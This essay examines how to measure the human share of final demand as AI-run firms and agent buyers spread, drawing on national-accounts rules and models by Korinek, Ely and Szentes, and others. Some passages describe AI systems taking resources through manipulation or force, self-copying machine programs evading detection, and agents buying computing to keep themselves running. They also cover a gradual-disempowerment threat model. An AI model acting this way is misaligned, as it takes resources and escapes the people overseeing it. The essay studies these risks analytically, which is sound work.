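# The human share of final demand in an economy of AI-run firms and machine customers

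## Final demand, and why it matters who the buyers are

Final demand is spending on goods and services that are not used up in making other products within the same period. It consists of consumption, investment, government purchases and net exports, which add up to gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what an economy produces in that period. In the United States, households do most of this spending, so firms have a commercial reason to make what people want, whether or not those who run them care about people.

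That reason holds as long as people are the customers. AI agents, software that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, can now order stock and pay for it. In time, a firm could earn much of its revenue from other firms and from machines. The human share of final demand measures how much of the buying still comes from people or serves them. It uses accounting rules that economists settled long before AI.

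### The circular flow and the output identity

A bakery pays its staff on Friday. The staff spend the money on rent, phones and bread. The landlord and the phone company pay their own staff, and enough of the money returns to the bakery as sales to cover the next Friday's wages. Economists call this the circular flow. Every payment in it is spending for one party and income for another. Richard Stone and James Meade built the first interconnected national accounts on that double entry while working out how to finance a war (van de Ven, 2022).

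The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American accounts, still works this way. Its *NIPA Handbook* describes three methods of calculating GDP, which in principle give the same total: adding up sales to final users, adding up the incomes and other costs of production (pay, profits, depreciation, and taxes on production less subsidies), or adding up the value each industry adds to the inputs it buys.

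A fall in wages first changes who does the spending. It does not by itself shrink total spending, which equals total income. If a bakery replaces its staff with software, the money it used to pay them becomes the software supplier's revenue or the bakery's own profit, and whoever holds it may spend it on things the staff would never have bought. If nobody spends it, output falls, which is a different problem.

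Sorted by type of spending, output is

Y = C + I + G + (X − M)

where Y is GDP, C is consumption, I is investment in buildings, equipment, software and stocks of goods, G is government purchases, X is exports and M is imports. Imports come off at the end because the figures behind the other terms mix foreign goods with domestic ones. BEA (2025) gives the example of retail sales data, which do not show where a product came from.

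In the US national accounts, consumption (C) includes spending by non-profit bodies that serve households, and investment (I) includes newly built houses that families buy to live in, so these categories do not separate people's purchases from all others.

Purchases that a firm uses up in producing what it sells, such as flour or a data centre's electricity, are intermediate demand, which the identity excludes. An economy's total supply must equal its total use, so total output plus imports equals intermediate purchases plus C, I, G and X. Subtracting intermediate purchases and imports from both sides gives the identity.

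GDP leaves out intermediate sales to avoid double counting, which BEA illustrates with the tyres on a new car. To use invented prices, a rubber plant sells $100 of rubber to a tyre maker, the tyre maker sells $400 of tyres to a car maker, and a family buys the car for $30,000. The invoices add up to $30,500, but the car's $30,000 price already covers the tyres and the rubber. In 2012, US gross output, which counts every sale along the chain, was $29.2 trillion, while GDP was $16.3 trillion.

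### Corporations do not consume

The System of National Accounts (SNA) is the international rulebook for these accounts. Its most important rule for machine buyers is that corporations, except the central bank, have no final consumption. The rule appears in the UN Statistics Division's *Chapter 5 (2025 SNA) / Chapter 4 (BPM7)*, a draft chapter for the newest edition. The chapter lists production, accumulation of capital and consumption as the three basic economic activities, and ties consumption to the satisfaction of human wants or needs. Households consume on their own behalf and governments consume on behalf of the population, while corporations produce and accumulate capital.

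The rule is old and seems unlikely to change. The UN Economic and Social Council adopted *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), a resolution on the new edition, without a vote in June 2025. The United Nations says the new edition keeps the basic theoretical framework of the 2008 edition.

Whatever a company buys is therefore either an intermediate input, like electricity, or an investment, like a delivery van, whether a person or software chooses it. An entity counts as a unit in the accounts only if it can own assets and be held legally responsible for its decisions. An AI system today can do neither, so its purchases belong to the firm or household whose money it spends. Even if a legislature granted an AI system legal personality, it could not be a household, because households consist of natural persons, so electricity it bought for its own purposes would not add to C. If it traded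 for profit, statisticians would presumably class it with the corporations.

Two small experiments show how this works in a shop. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, leased a store in San Francisco, gave an agent named Luna up to $100,000 and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the logo, the interior and the stock of books, candles and prints, and hired the staff, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). The shop is about as close as anyone has publicly come to an AI-run firm, one in which AI systems decide purchasing, pricing and investment, whoever owns it. It fits that definition only loosely, since people signed the lease and helped with permits, and Andon Labs is the formal employer. After four months the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*,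 citing the New York Times.

The same company put another agent, Mona, in charge of a Stockholm café. Mona opened accounts with wholesalers for bread and pastries, and also ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). To the wholesaler, Mona is a machine customer, meaning software that chooses and pays for goods, in this case for a firm. Bread that goes into a sandwich is intermediate demand. Gloves still in the storeroom at the end of the quarter are an addition to inventories, so they count as investment. Neither counts as consumption, but the sandwich does when a person buys it.

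A machine customer may also act for a person. If an agent orders groceries with someone's money and for that person's use, the purchase is household consumption, just as if the person had gone to the shop.

### Investment that never reaches people

So more trade between firms cannot by itself reduce consumers' share of final demand. If the café set up a separate company to buy its bread, gross output would rise, but final demand would still be the same sandwiches at the same prices.

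Investment behaves differently, because it enters final demand in the year of purchase whatever its purpose. Firms usually invest so that they can eventually sell something to people, as when a baker buys an oven expecting to sell bread for years, but the accounting rules don't require this. Suppose final demand is 100, of which households buy 70. If firms buy twice as many intermediate inputs from each other, households still buy 70 out of 100. But if firms spend a further 100 on data centres, power plants and chip factories whose whole output goes into building more of the same, final demand rises to 200 and the household share falls to 35 percent, even though no household buys less than before. Economists have modelled whether such an economy could keep going, and they do not treat the idea as absurd.

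Over a short period, investment can contribute much more to US growth than consumer spending does. GDP grew at an annual rate of 2.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026, with private investment contributing 1.35 percentage points and consumer spending 0.37, according to Advisor Perspectives' *An Inside Look at the Q1 2026 GDP Third Estimate* (2026). These figures are weak evidence of any change in who the economy serves, because they measure contributions to one quarter's growth rather than shares of total GDP. The investment figure also includes houses and inventories, and part of it may be imported equipment, which is then subtracted as imports. BEA warns about this last problem when it explains how to read the components of growth.

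The classification of purchases as intermediate or investment also changes over time. BEA has treated software as a fixed asset since its 1999 revision and research and development since 2013, and AI companies spend heavily on both. Reclassifying a purchase this way turns a business cost into final demand, which raises GDP and lowers consumption's share of it even though purchases are the same. BEA revises earlier years to match, but anyone who joins old published figures to new ones will see a false drop in the human share.

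### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) argues that this accounting matters. It argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI system rebelling, because institutions would stop needing them.

Consumer spending is around 70 percent of US GDP, and pay for labour is around 60 percent, so people are on both sides of the market. Each side supports the other, and the economy serves people without anyone having to plan for it. A person can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas find it worth their while to supply it, and that person has money to spend mainly because he or she does useful work too.

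This arrangement weakens if people lose their work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other tasks. AI may compete across nearly all cognitive work, which would leave people much less other work to move to. Money would then stop flowing mainly to workers, and households would lose purchasing power unless redistribution changed on an unprecedented scale. Separately, firms hand decisions about investment and suppliers to AI systems because competitors who do so are faster and cheaper. Kulveit and colleagues expect deliberate economic pressure, such as boycotts and strikes, to weaken. They put more weight on the undeliberate pressure of millions of ordinary purchases, which guide what firms make.

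Of the two ratios, labour's share gives this weaker support. Kulveit and colleagues call that share remarkably stable for over a century, whereas *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a paper on the macroeconomic risks of rapid AI adoption, uses a Bureau of Labor Statistics series in which it has fallen by about 19 percent (not percentage points) from its 1960 peak. The two sources use different datasets, which may explain some of the gap.

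If the decline is real, it shows that labour can lose ground over decades. But consumer spending did not collapse along with it, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves describe that spending as fairly stable. Households also live on dividends, interest, rent and government transfers, so their spending does not depend only on wages. The historical record covers a loss of about a fifth, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if the labour share went towards zero.

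The 70 percent figure shows who buys, and concluding from it who steers the economy is a reasonable inference. The figure also leaves out the schools, hospitals and homes that serve people but are counted as government spending (G) or investment (I).

Another objection is that if people own the machines, the profits are theirs, and they can go on spending without wages. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, attributes to the economist Tyler Cowen the assumption that humans will own every AI and thereby control it. thezvi rejects this on the grounds that owners will let their systems act autonomously because that works better, and those who insist on deciding for themselves will lose to those who don't. This is an opponent's version of Cowen's view, but the reply does distinguish ownership from control, which the objection conflates. A shareholder can own a firm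 outright and have little influence over what it buys, particularly if the firm reinvests its profits. The owners may also be a very small share of people.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

One of the two outcomes Kulveit and colleagues distinguish is relative disempowerment. People keep their wealth, and may grow richer through shares, redistribution or a basic income, while their role in the economy shrinks. Growth figures look excellent, but most activity may end up serving AI operations, and people can no longer direct resources towards goals they choose.

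In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to obtain necessities in an economy that looks wealthy. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Suppliers might let food or housing production decline because machine customers pay better. Markets might also move too fast for people to take part. Some things, such as entertainment, could stay cheap even when people can't afford housing.

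Both are scenarios, not forecasts, but they show what the human share can leave out. If final demand grows from 100 to 1,000 after general inflation and household purchases grow from 70 to 140, the human share falls from 70 percent to 14 percent, even though people buy twice as much as before. If the totals are the same but competition for land and power makes food, rent and heating four times as expensive relative to other things, the human share is still 14 percent, but a household that spends nearly everything on necessities can buy only half as much as before, despite having twice the money.

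Anyone building or judging such a measure therefore needs to answer several questions. Whose demand is it when an agent does the buying or a government buys for its citizens? What share of total demand is human, and should the total include investment, which may or may not end up serving people? Who owns the firms, and do their profits go to many people, to a few, or only back into the firms' own investment? How much bread and heating does the human share buy, and how much power does it give people to change what firms produce?

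## Whether firms can keep growing when people buy little

Those questions matter only if the human share can fall far. Many people doubt that it can, because firms need buyers, and a firm that replaces workers with machines takes wages away from its own customers or another firm's.

### Who will buy the products?

The best-known version of this argument is a story in which Henry Ford II shows the union leader Walter Reuther around a highly automated car plant and asks how he will get the robots to pay union dues. Reuther asks how Ford will get them to buy his cars. Reuther did tell a similar story, but not about Ford. *Quote in the News* (O'Toole, 2014) cites the website Quote Investigator, which found that Reuther placed the conversation in the early 1950s and described the other man only as a company official or one of the management people. The earliest record the site found is from a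 union conference on automation in November 1954.

In *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009), the software entrepreneur Martin Ford argued that a market economy could not survive full automation unless people received an income from somewhere other than work. He pictures the mass market as a tunnel full of moving lights. Each light is a person, and its brightness represents how much that person can spend. Businesses along the walls compete for the lights. As machines take over jobs, the lights dim or go out, and the businesses that saved on wages have fewer customers.

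In a panel transcript from Brookings (2015), one speaker drew the opposite conclusion from the same observation, arguing that robots cannot take people's jobs because "the robots do not eat". The speaker did not expect a society in which robots flipped all the burgers and nobody else earned anything by making them, because there would be no one to buy the burgers.

The prospect of everyone suffering does not stop any one firm from laying off its workers, because most of the lost sales fall on other firms. The burger example also leaves out demand from firms, since only people eat burgers. A firm that runs robots buys steel, chips and electricity, and its suppliers can grow on those orders.

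### Ghost GDP

The argument reached Wall Street in February 2026 with *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional memo dated June 2028. Citrini Research wrote it after discussions with the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah and labelled it "a scenario, not a prediction". Brady (2026) summarised its premise as AI being fantastic for profits and disastrous for demand. In the scenario, companies replace office workers with AI, the workers spend less, and companies with falling sales buy more AI to cut costs.

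Carson Group's *Will AI Lead to a Productivity Boom* lists some of the results of the memo's scenario. Unemployment reaches 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 share index falls 38 percent from its peak, while productivity grows faster than at any time since the 1950s and the owners of computing power become very rich. The memo calls output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy "Ghost GDP". InvestorPlace's *What If AI Working Is the Real Problem?* quotes the memo's remark that machines spend nothing on discretionary goods.

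The term is poor accounting, since everything counted in GDP is also somebody's spending. But the memo makes sense as a claim about which firms get the money. When a bank replaces its analysts with software, it may spend the money from their wages on servers, and GDP can hold up while nearby restaurants close.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that Citadel Securities, a trading firm, replied that the real crisis was ignorance of macroeconomic fundamentals. The obvious macroeconomic objection comes from the circular flow of income. Money that firms save on wages is income for somebody else, or it lowers prices and leaves other customers with more to spend.

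Layoffs alone therefore can't produce the memo's crash, and much of the rest comes from debt. In Citrini's (2026) scenario, the software company Zendesk breaches the terms of a $5 billion loan after AI agents take over customer service. Asset managers have placed such loans with life insurers they own, so the losses threaten household savings. House prices in San Francisco fall 11 percent in a year because borrowers with excellent credit took out mortgages based on salaries that AI has since made uncertain. A debt crisis like this can reduce total spending because frightened people and firms hold cash and repay loans instead of buying things.

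### A slump or a change of customers

When people buy less, the result can be a slump or a lasting shift in spending, and arguments about customers often confuse the two. In a slump, total spending falls because people or firms save money that nobody borrows to invest. In a lasting shift, total spending holds up, but more of it goes to things that do not serve people.

Suppose final demand is 100, of which households buy 70 and firms invest 30. Firms then automate, wages fall by 20, profits rise by 20, and households cut their purchases to 50. If firms invest the extra profit in data centres and power plants, final demand is still 100 and the household share is 50 percent. If they leave it in the bank and nobody else spends it, sales fall. Firms then have little reason to expand, so they may also cut investment, say from 30 to 15. Final demand is then 65, and the household share has risen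 to 77 percent.

People buy 50 in both cases. The human share of demand falls when firms have found other customers and rises when they have not, so a rising share during a recession is not a good sign. A central bank or government can often counter a slump by lowering interest rates or spending more. These measures do much less about a shift to other customers, because there was no shortfall in total spending.

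Reuther's question is a good one about slumps, but it is much weaker against a shift in demand, in which carmakers sell less and makers of electrical transformers sell more. In an April 2026 note, Citrini put the combined order backlog of four Korean transformer makers at $23.9 billion, or five to six years of work. Those orders are only weak evidence of a shift, because power grids also serve homes, but they do show that a manufacturer can be short of capacity without selling anything to consumers.

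### *The AI Layoff Trap*

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models why firms might lay off workers even when they can see that they will lose customers as a result.

The model has one sector with N identical firms. Each firm has L tasks, and either a worker does a task for a wage w or an AI system does it at a lower cost c. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the sector's product. When a worker loses a job, a fraction η of the wage comes back through new work or benefits. Total spending on the sector's product is

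D = A + λwLN[1 − (1 − η)α]

where α is the average share of tasks that firms have automated. A is "autonomous demand", meaning spending that does not depend on the sector's wages.

Consider an example with ten firms, 100 tasks per firm and a wage of $100 per task, so the total wage bill is $100,000. Workers spend 50 percent of their income on the product and recover 30 percent of any lost wages. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use these two percentages for illustration. A is $70,000. With no automation, workers spend $50,000 and D is $120,000. With full automation, the displaced workers have $30,000 in income and spend $15,000 of it, so D falls to $85,000, a drop of $35 per automated task.

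The ten firms divide all sales equally, so when one firm automates a task, it loses $3.50 of revenue and its nine rivals lose $31.50 between them. If AI costs $80 a task, the firm saves $20 and comes out $16.50 ahead, although the ten firms together are $15 worse off. Automating a task adds $16.50 to a firm's profit whatever its rivals do, so all ten automate everything, and each firm's profit falls from $2,000 to $500. A firm that refused would still lose the same sales because of its rivals' layoffs, and it would save nothing.

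This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off, so firms automate even when they foresee the result. More competitors make the problem worse because each firm then bears a smaller share of the loss. A monopolist would bear the full $35 and so would keep its workers. A universal basic income does not change the decision, because in the model it adds to A, which raises every firm's sales whether or not that firm automates. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that, of the policies they compare, only a tax on each automated task removes the distortion. The tax equals the loss a firm imposes on its rivals, which is $31.50 in this example.

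This severe form of the trap depends on AI being fairly expensive. In the illustrative figures, AI costs 30 percent of the wage, so a firm saves $70 on each task it automates, twice the demand lost. If installing AI costs nothing extra, all ten firms automate fully and each earns $5,500, up from $2,000, even though customers spend 29 percent less. With these spending habits, the firms would gain by jointly refusing to automate only if AI cost more than $65 a task.

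Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mostly assume that each further task is harder to automate than the last. If this difficulty is great enough to keep some people employed, firms automate too much even when AI is cheap, at about 1.9 times the rate that would maximise their joint profit in this example. The paper concludes that owners lose along with workers, but it is comparing actual profits with what firms could earn by cooperating. Profits may still be higher than before AI, so the model allows for firms that do well while workers buy less.

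It leaves that room partly because of A. Before any automation, the firms pay $100,000 in wages and get back only $50,000 from workers, so they need at least another $50,000 from elsewhere to break even. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe A as demand from outside the sector or from capital income, and their main equation holds it constant however much firms automate. Spending on the product can never fall below A, so the zero demand they warn of in their introduction cannot occur in the model.

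Holding A constant also assumes that automation creates no new customers. The $30 or $80 that a firm pays for each AI task is somebody's revenue, but the main version of the model doesn't track where it goes. An extension lets owners spend part of their profits on the sector's product. On the illustrative figures, the unpriced damage to rivals disappears if owners spend half their profits on it, the same share that workers spend of their wages. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, because owners tend to spend a smaller share of their income than workers do. The extension covers only owners' consumption and leaves out firms' investment.

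They argue that a one-sector model understates the danger, since people who lose their jobs cut back on everything. That is fair, but a model with several sectors would also have to include those that sell chips and electricity to the automating firms. Their model, with one sector and one period, can explain why firms that sell to wage earners might ruin their own market, but it cannot show whether the lost spending moved elsewhere. It is therefore relevant to a slump or one industry's decline, but hardly to a lasting shift. They describe the result as a structural vulnerability, not a diagnosis of a present crisis. Mass layoffs together with falling profits would be the sign of such a crisis.

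### Machines that make machines

The argument that firms can do without human buyers is also much older than AI. Around 1900 the economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky argued that production could grow even while consumption fell. He worked from Karl Marx's tables, which divided the economy into industries that make consumer goods and industries that make machines and materials. He claimed that these industries could buy each other's output if they grew in the right proportions. In his most extreme version, machines replace every worker but one, and capital keeps accumulating without disruption.

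Suppose 100 machines make 130 units of output a year and then wear out, and each unit can become either food or a new machine. In the first year, people eat 20 units and the other 110 become machines. Those machines make 143 units in the second year, of which people eat 15 and 128 become machines. In the third year, those make about 166 units, and people eat 10. Consumption has halved and output has grown by more than a quarter, with every unit either eaten or turned into a machine.

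The Marxist theorist Rosa Luxemburg accepted in *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913) that the tables balanced on paper, but objected that nobody would want such production. She argued that capitalists expand because they expect to sell to someone, and that making machines to make more machines gives them no reason to begin. She concluded that capitalism needs buyers outside itself, such as peasants and colonies.

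Her objection is strong as long as people decide what to invest in and want a return they can eventually spend. If investors stopped expecting an eventual sale to a person, they would stop building, and a slump would follow long before Tugan-Baranovsky's economy could appear. The objection is weaker if the decision-makers want size or power for its own sake. It also assumes that somebody has to want the outcome, which may not hold if competition eliminates any firm that does not reinvest.

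Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, drops that assumption. Economists ordinarily treat people as agents who consume and machines as objects that people invest in. Korinek treats both as entities that absorb spending, supply work and multiply or die out at some rate. A person absorbs food and housing, and a machine absorbs electricity, repairs and upgrades. He writes total output as a sum of the two:

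X_h + X_m = Y

X_h is what humans absorb, X_m is what machines absorb, and Y is what they jointly produce from human work, machine work and a resource in fixed supply, such as land or energy. The equation resembles the split between consumption and investment in the national accounts. A bakery's oven would count in X_m even though people eat the bread, so a large X_m does not by itself mean that people are deprived.

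Korinek then asks how many people and machines the economy could support permanently. If machines are not very productive, they compete with people, and each additional machine leaves room for fewer humans. If they are more productive, they make enough to support a larger human population as well, at least up to a point. An economy with machines and no people is also feasible, even if the machines are not conscious, because they can use up resources without wanting anything.

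How much people and AI systems each get depends on the resources they control. Under property rights, AI systems could start with assets or accumulate them by being more productive or more patient than people. They could also gain resources outside the market through manipulation or force. Korinek's example is computer viruses, which already take resources without paying. Competition for the scarce resource affects how much people can buy more than it affects whether the equation balances. All this answers Luxemburg on feasibility, but it leaves open why firms with human owners would ever move towards the machine-only end.

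### How consumption could vanish without anyone choosing it

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, offer a mechanism. Their economy has two inputs, hardware H and electricity E, and its output can become consumption goods C or new hardware H′:

C + H′ = F(H, E)

The model fixes the electricity supply at 1 to represent limited natural resources. Hardware wears out each period, so an economy must produce as much hardware as it uses to keep its stock steady. Consumption is whatever remains, F(H, 1) − H.

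The function F = 2√(HE) makes a convenient example. With E at 1, output is twice the square root of H.

| Hardware | Total output | Consumption | Consumption share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 2.25 | 3 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% |

People consume the most when the economy has one unit of hardware. Beyond that, an extra machine adds less output than it takes to replace it, so a larger stock leaves less for people to consume. At four units, replacing the machines takes all the output and leaves nothing for people.

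If a machine built in one accounting period runs in the next, statisticians would count it as investment. GDP would then rise from 2 in the first row to 4 in the last, while output net of worn-out machines falls from 1 to 0. Unlike Tugan-Baranovsky's economy, this one stops growing, because the electricity is limited.

Ely and Szentes assume that a machine's output has an upper limit however much electricity it gets, but the square-root function has no such limit. The limit matters at the zero-consumption end, where machines are programmed to turn even their largest possible output into copies, so nobody can get consumption goods out of one by giving it more electricity. The function F = 4HE/(H + E) has a limit and gives the same best point. Consumption then reaches zero at three units of hardware instead of four, so the pattern does not depend on the square root.

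In the model, software pushes the economy from the first row to the last. Each firm is one machine, whose program puts the first h units of output into new machines and the rest into consumption goods. People decide only how much electricity the machine gets. Every new machine runs a copy of the program of the machine that built it, and a copying error occasionally changes h.

In the efficient economy h is 1, so each machine replaces itself once and makes one unit for people. Suppose an error produces a machine with h at 1.1. Given the same electricity, it makes 1.1 copies of itself and 0.9 units of consumption goods. If each of its descendants also gets that much electricity, their number grows more than 100-fold in 50 generations, while the number of ordinary machines stays the same.

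### Why slightly imperfect transparency is enough

With full transparency, buyers can see each machine's program, so machines with different programs can sell at different prices. In the efficient economy of the example, the electricity for one machine costs 1. If buyers pay nothing for machines that over-copy, a firm running the 1.1 machine earns only 0.9 from its consumption goods, which does not cover the electricity. No other amount of electricity would make the machine profitable, so the owner leaves it off and it makes no copies.

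Transparency gives this protection only if the 1.1 machines are priced differently from ordinary ones. If both sold at the same price, a firm using a 1.1 machine would break even and keep it running, and these machines would spread. Both sets of prices are possible in a competitive equilibrium. Ely and Szentes prove that protective prices exist, but they do not show that a market will settle on them.

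If people cannot tell the programs apart at all, every machine gets the same electricity and the greedier ones spread. The surprising case lies in between, where buyers see an imperfect reading of how many copies the seller's machine made, equal to the true number plus an error between −a and +a. An ordinary machine makes one copy, so its readings lie between 1 − a and 1 + a. Ely and Szentes consider a harsh market that scraps every copy with a reading above that range. Even then, a small mutation grows by a factor of at least

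h × G(1 + a − h)

each generation, where G is the probability that the error is small enough for the machine to escape notice. The economy is unstable if this exceeds 1 for some h.

Suppose a is 0.1 and the probability of an error falls linearly as the error gets larger, reaching zero at both ends. A machine that makes 1.05 copies gets caught 12.5 percent of the time, so its growth factor is 1.05 × 0.875, or about 0.92, and its line dies out. A machine that makes 1.01 copies gets caught only 0.5 percent of the time, so its growth factor is 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, and its line spreads. Halving the size of a small mutation halves its advantage but cuts its chance of detection to a quarter, so a small enough mutation always spreads. The efficient economy is therefore never stable, however accurate the readings, and the only stable outcome is the one where machines make only machines.

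This is an answer to Luxemburg. Nobody in the model wants production for its own sake, and firms maximise profit throughout. People own all the firms and all the electricity, but in the stable outcome the price of both machines and electricity is zero, so people have no income and nothing to buy.

### Which assumptions carry the result

The proof shows that consumption is unstable, but not how long the change would take. In the example above, the fastest-spreading mutation is guaranteed to grow by about 0.5 percent per generation, which doubles its share in roughly 140 generations. With readings ten times as accurate, the guaranteed growth is a hundred times slower, and doubling takes about 14,000 generations. That is longer than recorded history for factories that rebuild their equipment every few years, but less than two years for software that copies itself every hour. These growth rates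 are minimums, since a real market might scrap fewer suspicious copies.

The result also depends on how rare errors near the limit are. Ely and Szentes assume that the errors have a continuous probability density, which makes such errors very rare. Suppose instead that every error between −0.1 and +0.1 is equally likely. The machine that makes 1.01 copies then gets caught 5 percent of the time. If buyers scrap those copies, its line shrinks by about 4 percent per generation. Lines with smaller mutations shrink too, and the efficient economy survives them. The theorem therefore requires readings that miss the smallest deviations almost every time, not just imperfect readings.

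Buyers in Ely and Szentes's model also draw no conclusions from readings inside the normal range. The model lets each machine's price depend only on its own reading, and in equilibrium every normal reading brings the same price. A real buyer or regulator could notice if the average across thousands of machines rose from 1 copy to 1.01, even if no single reading looked wrong.

The strongest assumption is probably that people can cut off a machine's electricity but cannot change its program. Firms today can usually retrain or replace the AI systems they run. If they reinstalled the efficient program on every new machine, each error would last for one generation and consumption would stay near its maximum. The mechanism is more plausible where AI systems write and select their successors and checking each successor costs more than the small losses it would prevent.

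Like Korinek and Tugan-Baranovsky, Ely and Szentes assume that everything the economy produces gets used. No one in their model hoards cash or defaults on a loan, so the model cannot produce a slump. It is relevant to the lasting shift because it shows that competition between firms does not guarantee that people remain the customers, even when they own every firm.

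## Deciding which purchases count as human

Telling whether people are being displaced as customers requires sorting purchases into human and non-human ones. This is easy when someone buys bread in a shop, but harder when software places the order or when a firm pays for something that people will use only later.

Three tests help decide which purchases count as human. The money test identifies who is poorer after the payment. The decision test identifies who could have bought something else, or nothing. The use test identifies who benefits, such as by eating bread, living in a house or receiving treatment. When someone shops at a bakery, all three tests usually identify the same person.

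In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by the company that makes the Claude AI models, the person who paid for a purchase did not always choose or use it. Anthropic gave 69 employees a budget of $100 each, and for a week Claude agents traded the employees' belongings without anyone approving the deals. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. He paid for it and has it, but he probably wouldn't have chosen it. Another employee, Mikaela, let her agent buy itself a gift for under $5. The agent chose 19 ping-pong balls with her money, and Anthropic keeps them in its office on Claude's behalf.

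### Which test should decide

When the tests disagree, one of them has to take priority. The money test is a poor choice, even though payments leave records. People own nearly all firms, directly or through pension funds and other shareholders, so tracing money back to its owners would count almost all spending as human. That would be true even in the economy Ely and Szentes describe, where people own every firm and end up consuming nothing.

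The decision test has the opposite fault. A household that left all its shopping to an agent would no longer count toward human demand, even if it consumed the same things as before. An executive who ordered chips for a factory that only builds more chip factories would count as a human customer.

The use test is the best default, because the measure is meant to show whom production serves. Almost anything might serve a person eventually, so the test needs a rule about timing. An intermediate purchase, such as a café's flour, counts the same way as whatever the firm makes with it. An investment counts as non-human in the year of purchase, unless people use the asset directly, as they use a home or a hospital. If a machine later helps to make something that people buy, that sale counts as human.

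The answers to the other two tests are still worth recording. A family that pays for its own bread can stop paying, but a patient in a free public hospital may use a lot of care and have no payment to withhold.

### Eight purchases

The table applies these rules to eight cases.

| Purchase | Whose money | Who decides | Who uses the result | Default ruling | Best case against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
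| Groceries ordered by a shopping agent | The household's | The agent, on the household's instructions | The household | Human | The agent may favour the shop that supplied it, so the order may not reflect what the household wants |
| An AI-run shop restocking | The company's | The agent | Customers, once they buy the goods | Human when a person buys the goods | Customers can choose only from what the agent stocks |
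| A data centre's electricity for a chatbot that people use | The operator's | The operator's staff or software | The chatbot's users | Human to the extent that people buy the chatbot for themselves | People who use a free chatbot buy nothing, so the ruling misses them |
| The same centre's electricity for training a model for internal use | The operator's | The operator's staff or software | The operator | Not human | The model may later improve something that people buy |
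| A firm buying equipment with its profit | The firm's, and indirectly its owners' | Managers or AI systems | The firm | Not human | The owners may be waiting so that they can consume more later |
| Spending from a foundation's endowment | The foundation's | Trustees | Whoever the foundation helps | Human if it pays for goods or services for people | No living person owns the money or can take it back |
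| Public health care and defence | Taxpayers' | The government | Patients, and the population as a whole | Human, with defence listed separately | Taxpayers cannot refuse to pay, and an army can protect a government from its own people |
| An agent paying from its own wallet for its own computing | Whoever legally owns the wallet | The agent | The agent | Not human, unless the agent is doing a job for a person | The owner could empty the wallet, and so is choosing to let the agent spend |

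The two data-centre cases may share one building and one electricity bill. Only the operator knows how much of the power runs the chatbot and how much trains the internal model. Software counts as investment, so if statisticians class the new model as software that the firm made for itself, the cost of the power used to train it adds to final demand even though nobody has sold anything. Power for the chatbot is only an input. An operator that moved half its computing from the chatbot to training could lower the human share without using any more electricity.

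Some chatbot customers are companies. A law firm's subscription, for example, is an input to legal work, which the firm may sell to a family or to another company. Free use is harder to classify. If advertisers pay for it, the cost can be passed on in the price of the products they advertise, such as shoes, which people buy. If investors cover the cost, no household purchase reflects it, however useful people find the chatbot.

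Much of what an endowment does is not final demand. Buying existing shares, for example, transfers ownership without producing anything. The use test counts a foundation's spending on vaccinations as human because people are the users. It would count spending on computers that serve no human beneficiary as non-human, even if every trustee were a person.

Of the purchases counted as human, defence has the weakest case. Citizens use it jointly, if at all, and they can't easily judge how much they are getting. The table lists defence separately so that readers can see if an arms race is raising the human share while households buy less.

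The last case depends on why the agent is spending. If someone asks an agent to plan a holiday and it pays ten cents for map data, the payment is part of a delegated purchase, which an agent makes with a person's money for that person's use. If the agent rents a server to keep itself running when nobody has given it a task, the purchase is self-directed. The payment record may look the same in both cases.

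### Whose wants an agent serves

Self-directed purchases may stay rare. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that demand for AI agents is derived demand, meaning that people want agents only for what they help them get. Someone who uses an agent to compare prices for gas grills, for example, wants a good grill or wants to spend less time finding one. On this view, a machine customer is a new way for a person to shop.

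Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to resist advertising that carries no real information. Firms would then get clearer signals about what people want and have more reason to produce it. If this is right, delegated purchases could reflect people's wishes better than the purchases people make themselves.

This argument is good for groceries but weaker for the economy as a whole. The chapter's abstract describes agents as acting for "human principals", meaning the people they work for, but a footnote widens "principals" to include firms and platforms. An agent that buys chips for a chip factory therefore also has a principal, and demand for the agent is also derived, but from the factory's plans. That leaves the original question of whether those plans serve people. The chapter also sets aside AI that surpasses people in every respect, the case in which self-directed buying would matter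 most.

Who supplies the agent also matters. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish a "bring-your-own" agent, which a shopper uses across sites, from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends its customers as a bowling alley lends shoes. The platform's agent is convenient and has better access to the site, but it may steer people towards whatever earns the platform most.

Hadfield and Koh (2025) explain in *An Economy of AI Agents* how delegation can go wrong even when nobody intends it. People can't spell out everything they want in advance, so an agent has to guess, and some of its guesses will be wrong. As a result, people get things they like less, and prices, which firms use to decide what to make, may stop reflecting what people want.

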